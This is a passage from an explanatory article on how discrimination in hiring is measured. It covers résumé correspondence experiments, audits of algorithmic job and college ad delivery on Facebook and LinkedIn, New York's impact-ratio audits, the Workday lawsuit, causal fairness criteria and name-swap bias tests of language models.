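The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection in 1993. Employers care about qualities that a résumé does not show, such as reliability. Neumark (2010) explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that the results can mislead if employers think these qualities vary more in one group than in the other, even if the qualities are equally good on average in both.

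Suppose a job requires 100 points of ability, and a person's true ability is their résumé score plus or minus an amount employers can't see. In both groups, half the people are exactly as good as their résumé. In Group 1, a quarter are 10 points better and a quarter are 10 points worse. In Group 2, a quarter are 30 points better and a quarter are 30 points worse. Employers know these figures, and how sure they need to be before they call someone is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. An applicant with a 25 percent chance of being good enough therefore gets a callback from 25 percent of employers.

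| Résumé score | Callbacks, Group 1 | Callbacks, Group 2, same standard | Callbacks, Group 2, if employers require 125 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 95 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 105 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 120 | 100% | 75% | 25% |

When employers apply the same standard of 100 points to both groups, Group 2 applicants succeed more often than the other group if their résumés are weak and less often if their résumés are strong. This happens because very high and very low levels of unseen ability are both more common in Group 2, so more of its applicants can make up for a weak résumé, and more fall short despite a strong one.

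The last column shows the opposite error. Here employers demand 25 more points from Group 2, but an experimenter who sent only résumés scoring 95 would find equal callback rates and might conclude that employers treat the groups alike.

What this objection refutes depends on the definition of discrimination. If employers call 100 percent of Group 1 applicants and 75 percent of Group 2 applicants with the same résumé, they are discriminating in the narrow sense. Kline and colleagues note that US employment law forbids this even when employers are relying on beliefs about productivity. Heckman and Siegelman's objection undermines the further inference that employers hold the groups to different standards or think one is worse on average. It also gives good reason not to generalise from one level of résumé quality to all others.

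### Neumark's correction

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* offers a correction for experiments that vary the applicants' qualifications as well as their names. It relies on how strongly callbacks respond to better qualifications. If the unseen qualities follow a bell curve, then:

```
callback rate = Φ( (résumé − standard) / spread )
```

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of people below it. A better résumé moves a group along the curve, but less far if the group has a wider spread. If an improvement in the résumé counts equally for both groups, the analyst can compare how far each group moves to find the ratio of their spreads, and then work out whether the standards differ.

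Bertrand and Mullainathan also grouped résumés by the callback rate their qualifications predicted, which allows a rough version of this calculation. From the lower group to the higher, callback rates rose from 7.18 to 13.60 percent for white names and from 5.37 to 8.60 percent for Black names. On the bell curve, these increases are 0.36 and 0.24 standard deviations. The implied spread is therefore about 1.5 times as wide for Black applicants (0.36 / 0.24).

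With that wider spread and the same standard, applications with Black names would have received callbacks about 16 and 23 percent of the time, well above the rates for white names. They received far fewer, so the corrected estimate shows a much higher standard for Black applicants, and the raw gap understates the difference. But the sampling error is so large that the ratio of the spreads could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6, and at the low end the raw gap would overstate the difference.

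The calculation also assumes that employers give the same credit for the same qualification, regardless of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that busy employers may stop reading when they see a Black name. Black applicants' qualifications would then have little effect on callbacks, and in the correction this would be wrongly counted as a wider spread. An experiment with more levels of résumé quality would give a more precise estimate of how callbacks respond to quality, but could not by itself show which explanation is right.

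### What else a name conveys

Employers may also infer an applicant's social class from a name, and the names in the 2004 experiment exaggerated the difference in background between white and Black people. Among babies with the white female names, 92 percent had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 84 percent of all white girls. For the Black female names, the figure was 61 percent, compared with 70 percent of all Black girls.

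If employers were responding to class, names from more educated families should have received more callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign of this within any group of the same race and sex. For example, 77 percent of the mothers of girls named Aisha had finished high school, compared with 31 percent for Latonya, but Aisha's callback rate was 2.2 percent and Latonya's was 9.1 percent. They also assigned addresses at random, and a better neighbourhood did not help Black applicants more than white ones.

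These tests were weak, because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. Kline and colleagues sent roughly 1,100 applications per first name and found no statistically significant differences between names of the same race and sex. When they later grouped the names by contact rate, they found two clusters that closely matched race but not sex.

This is good evidence that the particular choice of Black names did not produce the gap. It does not rule out the possibility that some employers assume everyone with a Black name grew up poor, but those employers would still be using race to guess at class.

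Names can suggest age too, because naming fashions change. Both experiments drew their first names mainly from people born in the 1970s, for Black and white applicants alike. Kline and colleagues also randomly assigned dates of birth, which made applicants between 22 and 58 years old. The contact rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for applicants over 40. Because dates of birth were assigned independently of names, age discrimination cannot explain the racial gap.

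### Whether race can be switched

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a deeper objection to these experiments, which researchers often describe as measuring the effect of race with everything else equal. She accepts that experimenters can change the signs of race, such as a name, but argues that race does not consist of those signs. If race is a social position, made up partly of how people with those signs live and how others treat them, then nobody can change it and leave everything else as it was.

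Names can signal class as well as race. One researcher might choose Black and white names from equally educated families, to remove class from the comparison. Another might choose typical names from each group, reasoning that the association with poverty is part of what being Black means to an American employer. Both could say that they varied only race. Choosing between the designs requires a view of what race is, which the experiment cannot provide.

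Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu extend the argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). A diagram with an arrow from sex to another variable treats sex as a separate trait that produces social consequences. They argue that many of these supposed consequences are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, the arrow from sex to department in the Berkeley diagram misdescribes the case, because being steered towards some subjects and away from others was part of what it meant to be a woman in 1973.

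A defender of the experiments can reply that they do not need to change anyone's race. On an interventionist view of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), by James Greiner and Donald Rubin, takes this approach and proposes studying the race that a decision-maker perceives, which experimenters can change by changing a name. Whatever race is, résumés with the name Lakisha Washington received fewer callbacks than they would have with the name Emily Walsh.

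This reply succeeds for the effect of the name, which is enough to show unequal treatment in the narrow sense. It does not answer Kohler-Hausmann's main point, because calling the effect racial discrimination requires an account of what the names mean and why employers should not act on that meaning. Few people would dispute that account for distinctively Black names on American job applications. Her objection is a bigger problem for studies of real applicants, in which the analyst must decide whether a school, a neighbourhood or a criminal record is separate from race.

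### Discrimination already in the file

A correspondence experiment gives Black and white applicants the same file. Real applicants' files may differ because of earlier discrimination, and the experiment removes that difference by design. Bohren and colleagues use the term systemic discrimination for the part of a disparity that comes from direct discrimination in other decisions. Total discrimination is the sum of the direct and systemic parts.

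Suppose that equally able people apply for a second job. Because of discrimination in hiring for first jobs, 80 percent of the white applicants and 40 percent of the Black applicants have experience.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Callback rate with experience | 30% | 25% |
| Callback rate without experience | 20% | 10% |
| Share with experience | 80% | 40% |
| Overall callback rate | 28% | 16% |

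Total discrimination is 12 percentage points. If employers treated Black applicants' files as they treat white applicants', Black applicants' callback rate would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24 percent. That would still leave a gap of 4 points, which is systemic discrimination because it comes from the difference in experience. The other 8 points are direct discrimination.

The gap can also be split another way. If employers treated white applicants' files as they treat Black applicants' files, the white applicants' rate would be 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 percent. The systemic and direct parts would then be 6 points each. The two splits differ because experience helps Black applicants more in this example. Bohren and colleagues' definition allows both calculations.

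To measure the two parts, they propose an iterated audit, which examines an earlier decision as well as the later one. They ran one by sending fictitious applications to firms in the automotive industry, where the experiment by Kline and colleagues had found large racial gaps. Some applicants had no work experience and others had one previous job.

| | White names | Black names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
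| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

The usual experiment, with experienced applicants, would find a gap of only 4 points. But the Black applicants would have had more trouble getting the experience in the first place. The hiring managers in the survey said that 55 percent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. At that rate, and if employers decide independently, the chance of getting at least one offer depends on the number of openings as follows:

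| Openings applied for | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 30 | 99% | 90% | 9 |

The earlier discrimination does the most harm when the number of openings is moderate, because most people of either race remain without experience when there are few openings, and most eventually get some when there are many. Bohren and colleagues' own calculation has the same pattern. In a town with the median number of openings, eight, total discrimination in the second round was nearly twice the direct discrimination.

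That estimate rests on about 1,000 applications and on managers' statements about offers, so the exact share is uncertain. The finding that experience helped Black applicants more is hard to reconcile with Bertrand and Mullainathan's claim that they gain less from better credentials. A first job may reassure employers in a way that honours or computer skills do not, but neither finding is statistically secure. The version of the study that Bohren and colleagues published in 2025 still attributes the result to both greater discrimination against inexperienced workers and the high value of experience.

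In one experiment with recommendation letters, almost all of the gap between men and women in hiring prospects was systemic, because it came from the letters. For wages, the effect of the letters was larger than the whole gap, because managers offered women slightly more than men when the letters were the same.

An iterated audit captures only the earlier decisions the researcher includes. The letter experiment began with identical résumés, so it left out any discrimination that affects what real women can put on a résumé. Each further step, such as schooling or a first internship, would need its own experiment and a way to measure how its results change the file the next decision-maker reads.

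## Job advertisements delivered by an algorithm

Experiments with invented job applications begin when an employer receives one, but many people never apply for a job because they never see the advertisement. On Facebook and similar platforms, the advertiser specifies which users may see an ad, and the platform decides which of them do by holding an automatic auction each time it has ad space to fill. The result depends on the advertisers' bids and on the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to click.

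Suppose 700 men and 300 women see an ad for a job. The advertiser may have asked the platform to target men, or more men may have been online. Other advertisers may have outbid this one to reach women. The platform may have favoured people with the right qualifications, or predicted that men were more likely to click.

The platform's report to the advertiser is consistent with all of these explanations, and it contains less information than Berkeley's admissions table. The acceptance rate here would be the share of available men or women who saw the ad, but the report counts only those who saw it. If 7,000 men and 3,000 women were available, the rate was 10 percent for both. If 5,000 of each were available, it was 14 percent for men and 6 percent for women.

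### Changing one feature of the ad

Lambrecht and Tucker advertised careers in science and technology on Facebook. More men than women saw the ad, although women were more likely to click on it. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that this happened because women cost more to reach. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, later tested this by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets, and less than 45 percent at high budgets. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach mostly men only because other advertisers outbid it for ad space shown to women.

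Ali and colleagues then kept the budget, timing and eligible users the same and varied the content. Each ad faced the same competitors and the same people online, so these could not explain a difference between the audiences. On average, men made up over 75 percent of the audience for a bodybuilding ad, and women made up over 90 percent of the audience for a cosmetics ad. The picture had the largest effect on who saw each ad. When the ads had no pictures or text but still linked to different websites, men made up 48 percent of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40 percent for the cosmetics ad.

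Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was classifying the pictures itself or only learning from users' reactions to them. They made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When all adult users in the United States were eligible, men made up about 60 percent of the audience for stereotypically masculine pictures and 45 percent for feminine ones, whether the pictures were visible or transparent. Users could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so this is strong evidence that Facebook's software classified the pictures and used the result to choose the audience.

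The same thing happened with ads for real jobs. Men made up 90 percent of the audience for lumber jobs, and women made up 85 percent of the audience for supermarket cashier jobs. For taxi jobs, 75 percent of the audience was Black. Ali and colleagues call these differences "skew" and do not claim that every skew is discrimination. A platform could reply that more men are qualified for lumber work, and US law allows employers to advertise according to genuine job requirements.

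### Jobs with the same requirements

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, answered this objection by pairing jobs that require similar qualifications but have different existing workforces:

| Job | Employer or industry with more women | Employer or industry with fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart, groceries (over 50% women) | Domino's, pizza (2%) |
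| Software engineer | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | Nvidia (19% of all staff) |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) |

Someone who can deliver groceries can also deliver pizza, so differences in qualifications should affect both ads equally. Imana and colleagues ran each pair of ads at the same time, with neutral pictures and the same eligible users. They repeated this with three sets of users on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

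On Facebook, the two audiences differed significantly in all nine trials. Instacart's ad reached a larger share of women than Domino's did, and Netflix's reached a larger share than Nvidia's. On LinkedIn, the difference was significant in only one of nine trials, and barely so. If a platform had no skew, nine independent tests would still produce at least one false positive 37 percent of the time.

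The counts for one set of LinkedIn users show no consistent pattern. Women made up 54 percent of the audience for Instacart and 49 percent for Domino's, but 46 percent for the jeweller and 52 percent for the car dealer. These tests were fairly weak. LinkedIn does not report users' sex, so Imana and colleagues made men eligible in some counties and women in others, and inferred sex from location. LinkedIn also hides very small counts, which left only about 300 to 500 usable views per ad. By the usual formula, samples of this size can reliably detect only gaps of at least 9 to 11 percentage points, so the trials could have missed a smaller skew.

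The advertiser's instructions could also have caused the gaps, because in these trials Imana and colleagues had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. They ran the Facebook ads again, this time asking it to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three trials for each job. The advertiser's choice of goal may therefore increase the skew but does not fully explain it.

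### What a pair of ads identifies

The paired design works because it removes the unknown number of men and women available. For any ad:

```
women who saw it      women available      women's rate
----------------  =  -----------------  ×  ------------
 men who saw it        men available        men's rate
```

The first fraction on the right is the same for both ads in a pair, so it cancels when we divide one ad's result by the other's. If women make up 60 percent of one audience and 40 percent of the other, the ratios on the left are 1.5 and 0.67. Women's chance of seeing the ad, relative to men's, is therefore 2.25 times as high for the first ad as for the second. We still do not know whether the platform favoured women for the first job, men for the second, or both.

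Any disadvantage that affects both ads equally also cancels out when the two are compared. If their budgets are too small to win the auctions for women, both ads may reach mostly men, with no difference between them. A paired audit can therefore reveal a skew caused by an ad's content, but equal results do not prove that men and women had the same chance of seeing the jobs.

Equally qualified men and women may also differ in their interest in a job. Women may be more likely to click on Instacart's ad, perhaps because they know more women who work there, and software that predicts clicks accurately would then produce the skew. If only qualifications should count, this would still be total discrimination as Bohren and colleagues define it. It would be direct discrimination only if the platform's software used the person's sex.

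### Colleges and race

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, used the same method to compare for-profit and public colleges. Black students make up 25 percent of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. The paired colleges had similar online programmes and were not very selective, so applicants' qualifications should have mattered little.

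Facebook's owner, Meta, does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads. The researchers therefore made Black voters eligible to see the ads in one part of North Carolina and white voters eligible in another, then swapped the areas to check that location did not explain the results. With neutral pictures of a logo or campus, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six trials, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

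The gaps grew when Imana and colleagues used the colleges' own ads, which showed students' faces. For Strayer and Colorado State universities, the gap was 7 percentage points in one trial with neutral pictures and 11 points in a trial with the colleges' own. The colleges' choice of pictures therefore added to a skew that was present even with neutral ones.

Seeing an ad more often is not always an advantage. Imana and colleagues cite evidence that students at for-profit colleges earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere. In another test, 52 percent of the audience for DeVry University's ad was Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's. DeVry had faced legal scrutiny over its marketing or recruitment, so its ad may not have benefited the people who saw it.

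### When an A/B test does not randomise the audience

Platforms also offer advertisers an experiment called an A/B test, which compares two versions of an ad. The platform randomly divides the eligible users into two halves and assigns each half one version. But Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that the platform still uses its predictions, not chance, to choose who within each half sees the ad, so the two versions may be shown to different kinds of people.

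Suppose that an employer tests two wordings of a job ad, and that the wording makes no difference to anyone. Among people who see either version, 20 percent of active job seekers and 5 percent of everyone else apply. The platform shows each version to 1,000 people, but predicts that version B will appeal more to job seekers:

| Viewers | Saw version A | Applied | Saw version B | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
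| Active job seekers | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Others | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 170 (17%) |

The employer sees only the bottom row and concludes that version B's wording is twice as effective. If the viewers had been chosen at random and half the eligible users were job seekers, both versions would have had an application rate of about 12.5 percent.

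An ad that works better in every group of users can still do worse overall. In an example from Braun and Schwartz, the first ad produces 12 extra responses per 100 people in one group, against 8 for the second ad. In a more responsive group, it produces 31 against 29. But the more responsive group makes up only 42 percent of the first ad's audience and 74 percent of the second's, so overall the first ad produces 20 extra responses per 100 people and the second produces 24. This is Simpson's paradox again, and the advertiser cannot correct for it because the platform does not report the groups.

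In a real test of recruitment ads for the city of Detroit in 2018, Braun and Schwartz found that women made up 52.2 percent of the audience for ads about a domestic violence unit and 47.4 percent for ads about patrol officers. An analyst could adjust for sex, but not for the unreported traits that affect the platform's predictions. Withholding each ad from a random part of its chosen audience would not help, because this would measure each ad's effect on its own audience, and the two audiences would still differ.

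An A/B test can still be useful to an employer who plans to advertise on the same platform, because the result combines the effect of the wording with the effect of the platform's choice of audience. Researchers often mistakenly attribute the whole difference to the wording. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviewed 133 published studies and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

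The audits by Ali and by Imana avoid this problem because they measure who sees each ad, not how people respond to it. They are designed to detect the same difference between audiences that spoils an A/B test of wording.

### Meta's correction for housing ads

The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* describes a 2022 settlement that required Meta to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing ads. Meta's system compares the people who see an ad with the eligible users, weighted by how many ads they normally see. It then raises or lowers bids to make the two groups more similar. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

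In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery by running the same ads with and without a housing label. They used ads for other products because advertisers must label real housing ads. The racial mix of views differed from the estimated target by more than 10 percentage points in all 18 comparisons without the label, and always by less than 10 points with it.

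The correction seemed much weaker for jobs than for housing. Black users accounted for 60 to 65 percent of the views of a hair product ad with no label, 55 to 60 percent with an employment or credit label, and 43 to 44 percent with a housing label. This test used one product and three sets of users, so it does not show how well the system works for job ads in general.

Across all the tests, the housing label also reduced the average number of people reached by about 10 percent. Some of the gain in equality came from showing the ad to fewer people in the group that had seen it more, without reaching more people in the other group. The settlement measures balance by views instead of people, so, as Imana and colleagues point out, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

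### What access to the platform would add

Outside auditors can vary an ad's content, budget, goal and label, and can choose who is eligible to see it. They cannot randomly choose who actually sees it or control competitors' bids. They could vary a user's stated sex by creating accounts, but most platforms forbid this. In a 2015 study, Datta and colleagues varied the gender setting on Google accounts and found that those set to female saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. They could not tell whether Google's algorithm or the advertisers were responsible.

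The settlement with Meta gave outsiders little additional information. Its independent reviewer checks totals that Meta supplies, but runs no test ads and has no access to Meta's internal data. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, and the required targets covered only housing ads.

Regulators can act without inside access to a platform. In October 2026, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı interviewed a lawyer about the Dutch human rights institute's finding that Meta had discriminated by sex in delivering job ads. The lawyer cited tests in which the campaign group Global Witness placed real job ads on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures.

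The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 allows approved researchers to request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Auction records could supply the missing numbers of men and women available to see an ad, and show how often a low bid or a low prediction kept the ad from a user. But access to these records does not by itself let researchers run an experiment.

With a platform's cooperation, researchers could switch off its predictions for a random share of the auctions and compare the audiences. This would measure how much the predictions contribute to the disparity, including through proxies such as browsing history. Researchers could also change the recorded sex in copies of user profiles and recalculate the predictions. This second test would detect direct use of sex but would miss software that relied only on proxies.

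## Automated screening of job applicants

Many employers use software to score, rank or reject job applications before a recruiter reads them. This software is easier to test than a human recruiter, because an auditor with access to it can submit the same application twice with one detail changed. But the audits that New York City requires under Local Law 144 rely on acceptance rates.

### Impact ratios

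Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. According to Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, the audit must report each group's acceptance rate and its impact ratio:

```
impact ratio = group's acceptance rate / highest acceptance rate of any group
```

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30 percent) and 42 of 200 women (21 percent). The women's impact ratio is 21 / 30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, the usual American test for disparate impact, a ratio below 0.80 fails. To pass, the tool would have to advance at least 48 women.

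The ratio does not reveal why the women fared worse. Here are two tools that produce it, neither of which advances anyone unqualified:

| | Tool that uses sex | Tool that ignores sex |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified men advanced | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Qualified women | 100 | 70 |
| Qualified women advanced | 42 (42%) | 42 (60%) |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |

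A screening tool that accepts women and men at equal rates can still discriminate against women if the women are better qualified, as in the earlier example of an engineering department.

Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a fixed threshold also works badly for very small and very large groups. If a tool decided by coin toss whether to advance each of ten men and ten women, one sex would fail the four-fifths rule 56 percent of the time. With 10,000 of each, a tool that advanced 50 percent of men and 41 percent of women would pass with a ratio of 0.82, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

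Ferrara proposes significance tests that account for group size, and a second kind of test for differences between groups among people with the same job-relevant features. An auditor who knew which applicants were qualified could use the second kind to distinguish the two tools in the table. If the records omit something that matters for the job, this test has the same weakness as comparing men and women within Berkeley's departments.

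Each violation of Local Law 144 carries a penalty of up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the state comptroller criticised the law's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend against a discrimination claim by saying that an AI system made the decision.

### Mobley v. Workday

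A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows how hard it can be to get even the data for an impact ratio. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join his age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

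The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject these classes and to break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says employers choose whether to switch on the disputed features, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

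Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This supports its argument that a rejection alone does not implicate the software, but it is weak evidence that the software made no difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their accounts of both groups of employers would be similar even if the software had halved older applicants' chances. Comparing everyone who applied to the same employers before and after they switched a feature on would be more informative.

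### Different tools with identical data

Even records of how well each applicant would have done the job might not show whether the screening discriminates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two scenarios that seem very different in fairness but produce identical data. The paper uses bell curves, but the argument also works with round numbers.

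Suppose that 800 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and that 600 from Group 1 and 200 from Group 2 would do it well. In the first scenario, the tool uses a test and the language each applicant speaks at home. In both groups, 75 percent of good workers and 25 percent of poor workers pass the test. The language reveals the applicant's group, and since good workers are more common in Group 1, using it makes the tool more accurate. The tool gives one point for passing the test and one for speaking Group 1's language. Two points make a high score, one a medium score and none a low score:

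| Group | Score | Applicants | Good workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 500 | 450 (90%) |
| 1 | Medium | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| 2 | Medium | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| 2 | Low | 500 | 50 (10%) |

In the second scenario, the score is the applicant's level of training, and training determines how likely people are to do the job well. In both groups, 90 percent of fully trained people, 50 percent of partly trained people and 10 percent of untrained people are good workers. In Group 1, 500 people have full training and 300 have partial training. In Group 2, 300 have partial training and 500 have none. These figures give the same table.

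The first tool penalises people for belonging to Group 2, because someone from that group who passes the test gets the same score as someone from Group 1 who fails it. The second tool bases its scores only on training. Yet the two tools must either both pass or both fail any criterion that uses only group, score and job performance.

One such criterion is equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in the same paper. It requires both groups to have the same acceptance rate among good workers and the same acceptance rate among poor workers. An employer who accepted only high scorers would violate it in both scenarios, by accepting 450 of the 600 good workers in Group 1 and none of the 200 in Group 2.

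The employer could satisfy equalised odds by accepting high scorers from Group 1 and medium scorers from Group 2. In both groups, 75 percent of good workers and 25 percent of poor workers would then get the job. In the first scenario, this policy is the same as using the test and ignoring language. In the second, the employer would accept partly trained people from Group 2 while rejecting equally trained people from Group 1.

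Adding columns for language, test results and training would not help an analyst who did not know what the columns meant, because we can calculate training from the other two. Knowing their meanings would let the analyst reason about which variables affect which, but that knowledge would come from outside the data.

### Criteria that use a causal diagram

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) responded with two criteria that depend on the causal diagram. The first uses a "resolving variable", a variable that group membership affects in a way we accept as fair. Choice of department might be one at Berkeley. A tool has unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from group to decision without passing through a resolving variable.

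Suppose we accept both job performance and training as resolving variables. In the first scenario, the path from group to language to score passes through neither, so the tool has unresolved discrimination. In the second, the only path runs through training, so the tool has none. We can use this criterion to tell the two tools apart only after someone has drawn the diagrams and decided which variables are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion computed from the data alone can make this distinction in general.

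In the first scenario, group membership affects performance by a route other than the score, yet half of the medium scorers in each group are good workers. A critic might object that this is a coincidence, and that the two diagrams would normally produce different data, with more good workers in Group 1 than in Group 2 among people with the same score. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such patterns arise naturally when people design predictors. The most accurate score already includes everything that group membership reveals about performance, so knowing the group as well does not improve the prediction.

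Their second criterion allows every path except those that run through a chosen proxy, such as a postcode. A tool has no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy by intervention never changes the distribution of its scores. With R for the score and P for the proxy:

```
P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p'))    for all values p and p'
```

Leaving the proxy out of the tool may not be enough. Suppose growing up in a postcode with poor schools lowers a person's test result by 4 points, and the tool uses only test results. The postcode then affects the tool's assessment even though the tool never receives it. To satisfy the criterion, the tool would need to receive the postcode and add the 4 points back.

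### Running the same application twice

When software screens applicants, an auditor can run an application through the tool, change one field and run it again. This shows how the field affected each applicant's score, whereas an experiment with human employers shows only an average effect. The auditor can test every real application this way, so the result does not depend on the quality of a few invented résumés. That dependence was part of Heckman and Siegelman's concern about correspondence experiments.

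Barach uses this idea to find individual decisions that changed because of an applicant's group. The method replaces sex, race, age and any chosen proxies with the values of the most favoured group, then scores the file again. Suppose the pass mark is 70. If an applicant's score rises from 40 to 55, the screening tool penalised that person, but they would have failed anyway. The method flags the decision if the score rises from 68 to 72, because the applicant would have passed without the penalty.

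Barach tested the method on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as acceptance, and on criminal risk scores, but not on a real hiring tool. With this method, reviewers could find 55 percent of the harmed people by checking 5 percent of the decisions, compared with 6 percent if they selected decisions by group membership. But the study counts people as harmed if replacing their protected features would change a rejection to an acceptance, and the method makes the same replacement. The result therefore shows that the method directs reviewers efficiently, but not that it finds every kind of discrimination.

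A tool can pass this kind of test and still disadvantage women through a proxy the auditor did not change. Suppose 10 percent of men and 40 percent of women have a gap in their careers, and a tool advances 40 percent of people without a gap and 10 percent of people with one. It would advance 37 percent of men and 28 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.76. Changing the sex on any file would have no effect, so the rerun would miss the disparity that the impact ratio shows. If career gaps do not predict performance, this is the same problem as the diploma requirement in Griggs.

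Biased training data can cause similar harm. If past managers underrated women's work, a tool that learns from their ratings may undervalue the kinds of experience women tend to have, even if sex is not one of its inputs. Barach reports that correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because features treated as merit in the study were still correlated with group membership.

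The test also covers only people who applied and the software's part of the decision. If an advertising algorithm showed the job mainly to men, a tool that treated every application equally would still receive few from women. And if the tool recommended 100 men and 100 women, a recruiter might interview 50 of the men and 35 of the women. An employer could study the recruiter's decisions by randomly varying the names on recommended applications. It could also measure how much the tool influences recruiters by hiding its scores for a random half of applications.

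### Name tests of language models

Employers can also use general-purpose language models to judge applications. Researchers have tested many of these models by changing the applicants' names, with conflicting results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists studies that found models favouring women and minorities, and others with the same basic design that found penalties for minority applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that the direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models.

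Another 2026 study, Lukk's *FairFund-Bench*, suggested that the format of the question might explain the disagreement. Lukk asked language models to judge appeals for charitable aid. When the models rated appeals one at a time, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names. When the models ranked appeals side by side, those with Asian names came 0.067 positions lower.

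Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each setting, they combined 12 invented applications with 40 pairs of names that signalled race and sex. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four. The researchers made 40,726 requests in total.

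None of its 36 main comparisons between groups was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half Lukk's difference. The acceptance rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower, with a margin of error from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 higher. Even the largest gap in that range is much smaller than the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers, although the applications were different.

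In lending, Black names raised ratings by 0.045 points, with a margin of error from 0.016 to 0.074. In a single planned test, chance would produce such a result about once in 400 times. But the correction for 36 tests requires the strongest result to be rarer than about one in 720, unless several others are also strong. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that the data could fit a small, consistent advantage for Black names in ratings, but they do not find the reversal that Lukk's results would predict.

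To check whether the method could detect bias, researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller gap included zero. A larger set of hiring rankings ruled out a racial difference as large as the 0.067 positions in Lukk's study. The lending and triage rankings were not precise enough to do so.

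List order had the largest effect in the study. Candidates who appeared first gained 0.11 positions in the ranking. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between demographic groups. The margin of error on the difference between the two includes zero, so list order may not matter more than race or sex.

### How the design of a test changes its result

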